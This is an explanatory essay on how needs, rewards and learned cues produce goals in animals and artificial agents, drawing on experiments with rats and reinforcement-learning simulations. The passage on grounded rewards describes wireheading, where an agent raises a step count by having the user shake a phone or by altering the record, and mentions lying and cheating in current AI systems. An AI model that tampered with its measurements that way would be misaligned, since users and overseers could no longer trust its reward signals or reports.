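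In the simulation, agents could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing, and they gradually learned to start it. Like the rats, they also overheated when the alcohol didn't arrive. This is a fairly easy test, because the agents had only two options and one was the response to be explained. The theory also predicts, more boldly, that animals can learn to take any useful action in advance, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this with allostasis, which they interpret as limiting anticipation to reflexes.

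By the same arithmetic, it can be better to let one variable get worse for the sake of another. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever in their review. A high temperature is a deviation from the set point, but it helps the body fight an infection, so the total deviation over time may be smaller.

### Taste as an estimate of need

Food takes time to digest, but animals find it rewarding at once. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for its body, and that the reward depends on this estimate. That would explain why food delivered straight into a vein isn't rewarding, and why animals like saccharin, which supplies no energy but tastes as though it does.

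The proposal fits a 1969 experiment by McFarland. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or directly to the stomach. Animals that received the water by mouth switched to the yellow key, and stopped pecking it as their thirst went away. Those that received it in the stomach never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. When McFarland delivered water by both routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount. They seem to have learned from water in the mouth, and to have stopped according to how much water they absorbed.

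Newer evidence makes this division look too simple. The sham-drinking experiments and the recordings of hunger neurons suggest that the brain's signal of need includes a prediction of what the animal is about to absorb. The theory computes drive from the current internal state, but it would probably have to use the brain's estimate of that state instead.

An agent that relies on estimates should also be slow to notice a change. Suppose each press of a lever delivers 1 gram of food for an hour, and then only an eighth of a gram. An agent that simply acts whenever a level drops too low switches straight from slow, steady pressing to faster, steady pressing. A homeostatic reinforcement learning agent still expects a full portion, so it waits as long as usual before pressing. It then gets far too little food and presses in a burst to catch up before settling into the faster rate.

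*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on rats' appetite for salt. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when short of sodium. In that state they are equally keen on lithium chloride, which tastes like ordinary salt but doesn't relieve the shortage, and they drink little potassium chloride. The simulated rats had one internal variable, their sodium level, and estimated from taste how much sodium each drink supplied, correcting the estimate through experience. Duriez and colleagues adjusted six parameters, including the set point and the learning rate, until potassium solution made up about a tenth of what the simulated rats drank when offered both sodium and potassium, as it had in a ten-minute test with real rats. When offered sodium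 and lithium, the simulated rats drank about equal amounts of each, as the real ones did.

They then compared the model with dopamine recordings. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In rats short of sodium, sodium and lithium solutions produced a strong dopamine response, but potassium did not. The first five of ten infusions of sodium solution into the mouth produced a larger response than the last five. The model's prediction errors showed both patterns.

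The lithium results are weak evidence for the model, because it assumes that sodium and lithium taste the same. The fading response to sodium is better evidence, because Duriez and colleagues had fitted the model to drinking, not to dopamine. They found no significant difference between the model and the recordings, but with only five or six rats they could easily have missed one. The model also predicts that rats offered only lithium will largely stop drinking it within 25 minutes. That would be hard to test, because lithium chloride makes rats ill.

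Overeating could come from a similar error. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the animal's need. Suppose that drive is the square of the deficit, the bonus is 16 and the meal supplies 4 units. At the set point, the total reward for the meal is −16 + 16 = 0, the same as for an ordinary meal of that size at a deficit of 2. The animal behaves as if it were 2 units hungrier than it is. With this drive function, any bonus T on a meal of K units has the same effect as the animal underestimating its level by T/(2K).

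In their simulation, agents that started 50 units below the set point settled at it when they ate ordinary food and above it when they ate palatable food with the same nutritional content. The reward bonus for palatable food was included to produce overeating, so this result doesn't confirm the theory, but it does show that misjudging a need and getting too much pleasure from food can lead to the same behaviour. The agents still stopped eating because the penalty for overshooting grows with each extra meal while the bonus stays the same.

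### Training agents on a falling drive

In the original theory, an idle agent's internal state doesn't change, so the agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, developed a continuous-time version in which the body constantly uses up its resources. They proved that the value of a state is its current drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted sum of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative when γ is between 0 and 1, more reward again means less deviation from the set point. Constant depletion also gives the agent a recurring goal, because an agent that has just eaten will need to eat again.

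The agent lived in a closed two-dimensional world with several resources at fixed places. It could walk, run, turn and sleep, but past a certain level of fatigue it could no longer run, and eventually it could only sleep. It could compute its drive from the start, but it had to learn how its body worked and where things were. After training, it predicted less future deviation at places near the resources it was short of, so it had learned which places were useful for which needs.

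Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, gave a similar agent two resources, with set points of 1 and 2. Early on, both levels fell below zero. After 6,000 steps the agent was starting to keep the first level near its set point, and after 8,000 it was getting close with the second. By 14,000 it walked straight to the resources when it ran short. An animal would die if its reserves ran out, but this agent kept exploring. Its needs were numbers that it learned to keep near a target, and the only consequence of failure was a negative reward.

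*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged animal in a physics simulator, with a neural network controlling its eight motorised joints. Ten red and ten blue food balls around the animal supplied two imaginary nutrients. Both nutrient levels fell steadily, and the animal died, ending the episode, if either strayed more than 1 unit from the set point. Each ball supplied 0.1 units, and an animal that started at the set point and ate nothing would die in about five and a half simulated minutes. The reward was the fall in drive, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting over. The reward had no term for walking or food, but the agents learned to walk to the balls and eat them.

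The researchers then checked whether these agents balanced their diets as animals do. If an animal's only food has the wrong mix of nutrients, the animal has to eat too much of one, too little of the other, or some of both. Biologists have observed several compromises. An animal may stop eating when its total intake is as close as possible to its ideal diet, or when its excess of one nutrient equals its shortage of the other. It may also get one nutrient right and ignore the other. Agents with three different metabolisms roughly reproduced these three patterns, using the same reward formula and learning method. The match is partly a result of how the researchers designed the metabolisms. For example, they got agents to ignore a nutrient by keeping its level in the body constant.

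In training, blue balls supplied the blue nutrient, but in the tests every ball contained the same mix. When the mix was mostly red, agents with the first kind of metabolism ate too much of the red nutrient. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that these agents were short of the blue nutrient and kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training. Learning was switched off during the tests, so the agents couldn't learn to correct the mistake. But like the rat that keeps going to where the water used to be, they seem to have been acting out of habit.

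In another experiment, the researchers weighted deviations in the blue nutrient up to 16 times as heavily in the drive as deviations in the red one. The agents then let their red level stray further from its set point, although too little or too much red could still kill them. They followed the drive the designers had written, even where it was a poor guide to what their bodies needed. Similarly, well-fed mice worked for food after researchers stimulated their hunger neurons.

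*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports a wider range of skills in Crafter, an open-ended game world, where agents trained to keep their bodies in balance learned to find food, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that planned ahead when resources were sparse. Those agents directly minimised their deviations from balance and a penalty for moving, instead of learning from falls in drive. Planning therefore seems to depend on having variables to regulate over time, not on using falls in drive as the reward.

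### Where the set points come from

In all of these systems, the designers supply the set points and the drive function. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution did this for animals. The agents learn how to reach the set points, but not which ones to have. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which applies the same reward to agents that can sense a partner's internal state, argues that set points aren't arbitrary because an agent's viability depends on them. This is true within the nutrition model, where the set point is in the middle of the range in which the agent can survive, but the designers also chose that range and could have chosen a different one.

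Even in animals, nobody knows how to measure the drive function directly. Duriez and colleagues point out that brain activity that seems to track an internal state could represent either the state itself or the drive that depends on it. Researchers therefore have to infer the drive function's shape from the behaviour it is used to explain, which brings back a little of the circularity the theory was meant to remove.

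The circularity gets worse for goals that have no bodily variable behind them. Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that the body regulates, and leave company and novelty for later work. Yoshida and colleagues propose extending it. They cite Juechems and Summerfield's suggestion that people's financial targets work as set points for money, and evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus may track an animal's need for company. The need for company is the more promising case, because researchers can look for a signal in the brain. If someone saves until they have $10,000, we can say that was their set point, but the saving may be our only evidence for it. We would also have to say that the set point keeps moving for people who never feel they have enough.

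Laurencon and colleagues list self-sacrifice, gambling and the desire for recognition as hard cases. They also warn that the algorithm may fail to settle on a policy if it has too many variables, so adding one for each case wouldn't necessarily help. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) suggest a way to avoid adding variables. They hypothesize that curiosity could emerge in an agent whose only built-in objective is to stay alive, provided that its network can remember recent events, but they report no experiments on this.

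The learning algorithm receives only a number, even for hunger and thirst, so the regulated variable could just as well be a count of unanswered emails, with a set point of zero. The mathematics explains how a need could produce a goal without requiring the variable to belong to a body.

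## The view that suitable rewards can produce goals without needs

If an artificial agent can regulate a count of unanswered emails as an animal regulates blood sugar, perhaps a goal doesn't require a set point, only a reward for the right behaviour. On this view, hunger and thirst are two of several sources of reward. In examples from McGill University lecture slides, an animal may aim to minimise hunger, a Go-playing program to win as often as possible, and a kitchen robot to keep the kitchen clean. The view began with experiments in which animals worked hard for things their bodies didn't need.

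### Saccharin

In 1950, the psychologists Sheffield and Roby used saccharin, which supplies no energy, to test Hull's claim that a reward works by reducing a need. Hungry rats learned to work for a saccharin solution. Sheffield and Roby compared this to sham feeding because the rats were no better fed afterwards.

Saccharin seems to keep its appeal for rats. This is evidence against a reply that a supporter of Hull could make, that the sweet taste was a *secondary reinforcer*, rewarding only because it used to accompany food that relieved the rats' hunger. A secondary reinforcer should lose its power when it stops predicting food, but rats that had saccharin every day for 165 days showed no decline in their preference for it. Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, also mention a 1964 study in which young rats preferred saccharin to lactose, although lactose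 is the sugar in rat milk.

Valenstein and Weber doubted that saccharin was such a good test. They injected rats with enough insulin to kill about half of untreated animals, then let them drink saccharin solution, glucose solution or water. Glucose protected the rats. Over nine tests, significantly more rats died in the saccharin groups than in the water groups, so saccharin evidently affects the body, possibly by making the pancreas release more insulin. That wouldn't help Hull's theory, though, because extra insulin lowers blood sugar and so should increase the rat's need for food.

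There is better evidence that nourishment matters. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone was enough to make animals prefer a drink and consume more of it. But animals increased their efforts over time only when they were working for sucrose, not for a sweet taste without nutrition. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment in which Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then put liquid food directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour.

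McFarland's thirsty animals, by contrast, never learned to peck a key that sent water to the stomach. Perhaps the rats learned because they could connect a flavour with the food. In any case, both taste and nourishment can be rewarding, as we would expect if need is only one source of reward.

### Puzzles and curiosity

In a 1950 paper, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues list several similar findings in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross a painful electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Psychologists call this *intrinsic motivation*, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable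 in itself.

Two findings count against explaining this by secondary reinforcement, in which exploring becomes rewarding because it has often led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection, and the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without any further pairing with food. In 1954 Myers and Neal Miller reported a "failure to find a learned drive based on hunger" and evidence for learning motivated by exploration. The result was striking because Miller was the leading defender of drive reduction.

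Another reply was to add a drive. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive to explain the monkeys' behaviour, and a supporter of Hull could likewise propose a curiosity drive. This can make the theory untestable, for the same reason that treating people's savings targets as set points can. Nobody has found a bodily deficit that solving puzzles corrects, so the monkeys' behaviour may be the only evidence for the drive. If we could invent another drive for every new behaviour, no experiment could show that an animal had acted without one.

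A curiosity drive would be testable if it came with a prediction, for example that the drive grows with every hour in a bare cage. But it is unclear what should reduce the drive. If unfamiliar things arouse curiosity, an animal that seeks them out is increasing its own drive, which should be unpleasant according to Hull's theory. If the drive is boredom, unfamiliar things could relieve it. But a hungry rat that leaves its food to explore would then have to be more bored than hungry, and we would need a way to measure its boredom without relying on its exploration.

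### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The psychologist James Olds found a more dramatic case by accident. In a later article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he describes putting a rat with an electrode in its brain into an enclosure about three feet square. Whenever the rat entered one corner, he stimulated its brain electrically for half a second. The rat left the corner after the first pulse but soon came back, and after the third it stayed there.

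In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a lever to switch on an electric current in their brains. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the front of the brain, spent over 75% of the time responding when the current was available and under 22% when it wasn't.

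*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes in more detail how hard the rats would work. Without stimulation, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because it stepped on the pedal when it looked out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding stimulation, rats pressed at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000 times with electrodes in the most effective region. Each press gave at most half a second of current, so a rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

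These rats were working to add stimulation, which conflicts with Hull's account as Olds understood it. On that account, needs cause strong stimulation in the nervous system, and reward is a fall in that stimulation. In one early experiment, stimulation was rewarding at 36 of the 76 places tested in the brain and unpleasant at only 11.

Critics suggested that the current merely excited the rats, and that an excited rat in a small box would keep hitting a large pedal. Others suggested that each pulse left something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. The itch explanation would have been consistent with drive reduction, since the rat would be pressing to get rid of an unpleasant state.

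Olds tested these ideas by having rats run a maze for brain stimulation over four days. The first run of each day averaged over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. On the later days, the rats had received no stimulation since the day before, so any itch it left would have had to last overnight. Accidental presses couldn't explain how the rats learned the route either.

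In another test, the rats could stimulate themselves three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more pulses at another. Olds gradually increased the shock to their feet until they stopped crossing. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without it. According to the 1958 paper, the drive for stimulation was up to twice as strong as the hunger drive or more, while according to the later article, the rats took four times as much shock.

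The current may still have been activating systems that evolved to serve bodily needs, as with the stimulated hunger neurons in mice. Hunger made rats press faster when the electrodes were at certain sites, and male hormones had a similar effect at other sites. Olds concluded that the brain has separate reward systems for food, sex and so on.

Even so, these systems don't work as Hull's theory predicts. Stimulating a brain region that makes rats eat was among the strongest rewards, whereas stimulating a region that makes them stop eating was unpleasant. Olds came to think that eating, once started, tends to continue until a separate mechanism stops it. A serious shortage of food can start a meal, but the sight or smell of something tasty is often enough.

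The rats' behaviour fits the definition of a goal fairly well. They improved their route through the maze and crossed a painful obstacle, and in another experiment they pressed one pedal as many as 100 times to get access to the pedal that stimulated their brains. Some kept up their pressing rates through months of daily tests. The experiments show that an animal can pursue a goal without a present need for what it is pursuing, but they can't show that a creature with no needs at all could have goals, because the rats still had bodily needs.

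The same experiments also show that this can harm the animal. Olds describes rats that could get food for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough for a healthy meal. When they could also stimulate their brains during that time, they almost entirely gave up eating and would have starved if the experimenter hadn't intervened. Saccharin can have a similar but milder effect. In a study by Valenstein, rats on restricted food preferred a saccharin solution to a 3% glucose solution, although the glucose would have given them some of the energy they lacked. This result doesn't always occur, but when it does, a taste that usually helps an animal choose food leads it to the wrong drink.

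### Why evolution might reward more than eating

Olds suggested that evolution might produce rewards that don't depend on a present need because an animal that waited until it was starving would always be close to death, while one that enjoyed eating and hoarding would have something stored for lean years. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave a general account of this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which treats an animal's rewards as something that evolution selects because animals that learn from them do well.

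The account depends on keeping reward and *fitness* separate. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life, such as the number of offspring it has or the amount of food it eats. The agent doesn't receive this score. It learns from a *reward function*, a rule that gives it a reward for each situation. The best reward function, r*, is the one that produces the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

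Here h is the agent's history when it learns from reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might live in.

To search for r*, the researchers pick a reward function and give it to an agent with no experience. They put the agent in a randomly chosen environment, let it learn for a lifetime, and record its fitness. They repeat this many times and average the results, then do the same with other reward functions and keep the one with the best average. This process involves two kinds of learning, since the search identifies what is useful across many environments while each agent learns where things are in its own.

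In one of the later simulations by Singh and colleagues, the agent is a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, but the bird can't see it until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

The reward function has two parts. One is a reward for having just eaten. The other is a novelty bonus for doing something that the bird hasn't done recently in the same place, equal to

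1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since it last did it. The bonus is 0 for an action that the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The search looks for the best weights to put on the two parts. These are the averages over 200 simulated environments:

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
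| No reward (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. It planned its route with a model of the world that assumed its current observations were all it needed to know. After it had eaten a worm in one place, the model wrongly predicted food there again, and the bird got stuck. Under the reward function that led the bird to eat the most worms, the model was just as bad, but a novelty bonus kept the bird moving between the corridors. Doing something for the first time in ten steps earned it 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, which is six times the reward for eating.

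The same method can also produce something like a need. In the 2009 paper, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone included a penalty for being thirsty. The penalty helped the agent eat by encouraging it to drink, even though drinking added nothing directly to its fitness. The best penalty was only 0.04. If relief from thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank often but didn't eat enough.

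Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards like food and rewards like play. Both are rewarding because they helped earlier animals succeed, though food contributes to success more directly. If this is right, needs are one way evolution gets animals to behave usefully, and an agent can have goals without them.

These simulations are evidence that such rewards can help, but not that evolution found them. The researchers chose which features the reward could depend on, so the novelty bonus was available from the start. They also chose how to measure fitness, and their agents never died of hunger. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, used a more realistic set-up in which agents had to maintain their energy to live longer and have more children. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with small changes. Positive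 rewards for food evolved without anyone scoring each reward function, which suggests that need-based rewards arise naturally when reproduction depends on survival.

Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, so needs may still explain where their goals came from. But mathematically, fitness can be any score for an agent's history. If developers keep the agents that are best at fixing software, the same process could favour motives that help with that task, whether or not the agents must do anything to survive.

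Singh and colleagues also point out that these indirect rewards make up for an agent's limitations. With enough time, a stable environment and a good enough representation of it, an agent could learn the best behaviour from a simple reward for fitness. The bird needed a novelty bonus because its model of the world was poor. A capable artificial agent may therefore not need the same mixture of motives as an animal.

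### Intelligence without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent without a body could be intelligent, by which they mean that it could have motivation, make predictions, understand cause and effect, and learn from experience. *Grounding* is a consistent connection between symbols and things outside them. For example, the word "passed" in a programming agent's records is grounded if its use reliably depends on whether a program has passed its tests.

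Their argument about motivation starts from the fact that a system that only predicts text has no reason to rank one outcome above another. To have a goal, a system must be able to tell which situations are better or worse for reaching it, and they say this ranking has to come from a connection to its environment, though that environment could be digital. On their account, keeping a body alive takes intelligence because it is a long-lasting and difficult goal, and other goals could be just as demanding.

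They imagine, for example, a language-model agent that has to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It can use the internet, write its own tools and keep files as a memory. It might sell code fixes or small programs, check which work pays best, and do more of it. A person helps with things like identity checks but only follows the agent's instructions. The agent has a goal and can measure its progress, but it has no body to look after.

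This is a good argument against requiring a body for goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether the goal would be the agent's own, because the person in the example sets it. Ma and Narayanan say that creating new goals independently is a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, and that an "uncaring" algorithm could be intelligent. Someone who holds the weak form of the bodily-needs view could accept all of this and still expect the agent to drop its goal when something distracts it. The example also assumes that computing and energy are essentially free for the agent, so it never has to choose between its task and its own upkeep.

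### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a practical way to give artificial agents such goals. They worry that human judgement limits what agents can learn. If people rate an agent's cake recipes by reading them, the agent learns to write recipes that look good to those people. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the agent can learn something the raters didn't know.

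They call rewards of the second kind grounded, because these rewards depend on what happens in the world. An agent helping someone get fit might receive rewards based on the person's heart rate, sleep and number of steps, while an agent teaching Spanish might receive them for exam results. Their list of possible signals also includes energy use and hunger, but hunger is only one measurement among many.

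TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* describes one example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof learned by repeatedly trying to prove statements in a system that checked whether each proof was valid. The check didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the learning involved no bodily need.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a valid proof is exactly what the developers want. A step count is only a rough sign of fitness. An agent could raise it by persuading its user to exercise, but also by getting them to shake their phone or by altering the record. Similarly, the electrode gave the rats the reward without the food or sex that would normally accompany it. In artificial systems, this kind of interference with the reward is called wireheading. Grounding a reward in a measurement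 doesn't prevent wireheading, since the agent may be able to change the measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure.

Silver and Sutton propose letting people adjust the reward. A second learning process would choose and weight the measurements used in the reward according to whether the user was satisfied. If the fitness agent caused its user to exercise too much, the user's complaints would change the reward. This could correct many ordinary mistakes, but it makes the user's satisfaction another signal that the agent could learn to influence.

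*The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that the proposal doesn't solve alignment, the problem of getting an agent to want what its developers intend. Its author expects developers to be able to correct much of the lying and cheating in current systems by finding it and training against it, but is concerned about future agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part. Such correction depends on someone noticing the problem in time, as the experimenter did with the starving rats.

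## The view that motives are built from cues, bodily states and past rewards

Needs and rewards usually act on an animal together, and the third view explains how they combine. On this view, when an animal meets something, or a cue for it, its brain works out how attractive that thing is from what the animal has learned about the cue and the present state of its body. The animal doesn't have a fixed want for each thing it needs. For example, someone who is slightly hungry may not think about food until they smell bread from a bakery. They were just as hungry a minute earlier, and the same smell would hardly affect them after a large lunch.

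According to Berridge, Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that the strength of this attraction depends on the animal's internal state. The pleasure of the reward also depends on that state, an effect called alliesthesia. Warmth is pleasant when we are cold, and even seawater tastes good to an animal short of sodium.

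### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists assumed that dopamine makes rewards pleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how taste experiments changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can judge from a rat's face how much it likes a taste. If dopamine made rewards pleasant, drugs that block it should have reduced the lip-licking, but they had no effect.

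In another experiment, a toxin destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two brain regions that matter for motivation. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when the researchers put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating dopamine systems made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they liked it more.

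In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that dopamine gives rewards their incentive salience, or "wanting", but does not produce pleasure, or "liking". This kind of "wanting" need not be conscious. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons gave them a placebo, but pressed the cocaine button more.

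Suppressing dopamine lowers how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who have become apathetic about food still give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls accepts that wanting and liking can separate but regards this as unusual. Rolls argues that wanting normally operates through reward value, and that the exceptions often involve drugs, disease or some other interference with dopamine. That is a fair description of the experiments above. They show that a brain can produce wanting without liking, but not how often this happens in a healthy animal.

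### The lever that signalled salt

If the brain computes wanting afresh, a change in bodily state should be able to make an animal want something that it has only ever disliked. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. (This is Mike Robinson. Berridge's co-author on addiction is Terry Robinson.)

The experiment used 12 laboratory rats that had never been short of sodium. From time to time a metal lever came out of the chamber wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered a salt solution three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signalled a sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. The liquids arrived whether or not the rats pressed a lever. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt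 lever appeared they turned away, and sometimes they stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers gave the rats two drugs that produce an intense appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers again without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

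At this point the rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting. When the researchers gave them the solution later that day, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of liking it as before, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive to them. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they were less interested in the lever, although they had not tasted the solution again.

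The rats' behavior is hard to explain as only an attempt to relieve the discomfort of lacking sodium, because the dry metal lever had never given them any relief and they treated it almost as if it were food. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, also point to brain activity in other rats from the study. A midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons became clearly more active when a rat was short of sodium and saw the salt lever, but not from the shortage alone.

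A more serious doubt is whether the state was new to the rats. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, suggests that they may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium while eating slightly salty feed. The essay raises this as a possibility to check, not as the most likely explanation. If so, the rats had some relevant experience, but they still had to extend it to a taste that had disgusted them dozens of times.

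### How a bodily state could change a learned value

The simplest way for a learner to remember a cue is to store a single number for it, the cue's value, and adjust that number a little after each experience. Dayan and Berridge call this model-free learning, because the learner keeps no model of what the cue predicts. In an example from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), the value of a cue for strong salt starts at 0 and approaches −1.3. Each experience moves the value about 28% of the remaining distance, so it reaches about −1.25 after ten experiences.

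Suppose the learner now becomes short of sodium. When the lever next appears, its stored value is still −1.25 because nothing has happened to change it, so the learner avoids the lever. If no liquid follows, the value moves towards zero, to −0.90 and then −0.64, but never becomes positive. Even if the learner did taste the salt, and found it as good as it used to be bad, the value would be −0.53 after one taste and −0.01 after two. It would become positive only after the third taste, whereas the real rats approached the lever before they had tasted anything.

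Zhang and colleagues therefore add a state factor, κ (kappa), which represents the animal's present appetite. It is 1 when the animal is in the same state as during learning, higher when its appetite is stronger and lower when its appetite is weaker. If V is the learned value, the factor can act in either of two ways:

wanting = V × κ

wanting = V + log κ

This is what the two versions give for the salt lever, using natural logarithms:

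| State factor κ | V × κ | V + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −2.51 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −5.01 | +0.13 |
| 5 | −6.27 | +0.36 |

Multiplication works well for a food cue that becomes more attractive as an animal gets hungrier. But it can't make a negative value positive, and a κ of 5 would make the salt lever five times as repellent. Addition can make the lever's value positive if κ is more than about 3.5.

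Adding a constant preserves the animal's order of preference among different strengths of salt, whereas multiplying by a negative κ would reverse it. If the values are −0.3, −0.8 and −1.3, adding 1.6 to each gives 1.3, 0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying them by −1 gives 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, which makes the most disgusting solution the best. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what happens when a whole group of rewards changes from bad to good or the reverse.

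Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of sodium affects cues for salt but not cues for sugar. This works only if the animal knows what each cue predicts. Dayan and Berridge point out that a stored value by itself doesn't record which outcome it came from. A value of −1.25 could just as well have come from an electric shock. The rats must have learned that the lever meant salt, and their brains must have combined this with their need for sodium.

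The experiment supports this general idea better than the exact formula. Nobody measured κ separately and used it to predict how strongly the rats would approach the lever. Zhang and colleagues also choose between addition and multiplication according to whether the value has to change sign, which makes the model easier to fit to known results.

### Actions that don't follow the body's state

The rats in the salt experiment responded to a cue, and nothing they did affected what they got. When an animal has to act to obtain something, its behaviour often does not reflect a new bodily state.

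Researchers use a procedure called *outcome devaluation* to test whether an action is goal-directed. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less valuable to it, for example by pairing the food with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill. Then they give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, so that it can't learn from the results of pressing. If it presses less than before, its pressing depended on what the food was worth to it. If it presses just as much, researchers usually conclude that it was acting out of habit.

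Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them after they had eaten freely. They pressed less than hungry rats only if they had previously eaten the same food when they weren't hungry. Otherwise, they pressed just as much. Anthony Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this finding in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. The rats apparently had to eat the food when full to learn that it was worth less to them in that state. Balleine and Dickinson call this process *incentive learning*.

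Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same with thirst. They let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution, half of them when thirsty and half when not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. In the final test the lever delivered nothing, and half of each group had been free to drink as much water as they liked. The table gives the number of presses as a percentage of those in the last training session:

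| State when first drinking the solution | State in the test | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row were no longer thirsty, but they pressed at least as much as the thirsty ones. Only the rats in the last row, which had already drunk the solution when they weren't thirsty, pressed significantly less than the others. Hull's formula, which multiplies habit by drive, predicts that both groups without thirst would press less.

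A second experiment showed that the rats weren't simply acting out of habit. Each rat learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another, and had drunk one of the solutions beforehand when it wasn't thirsty. When tested without thirst, the rats reduced the action that had produced that solution relative to the other action. They knew which action led to which drink, but they had to drink a solution when they weren't thirsty to learn what it was worth in that state.

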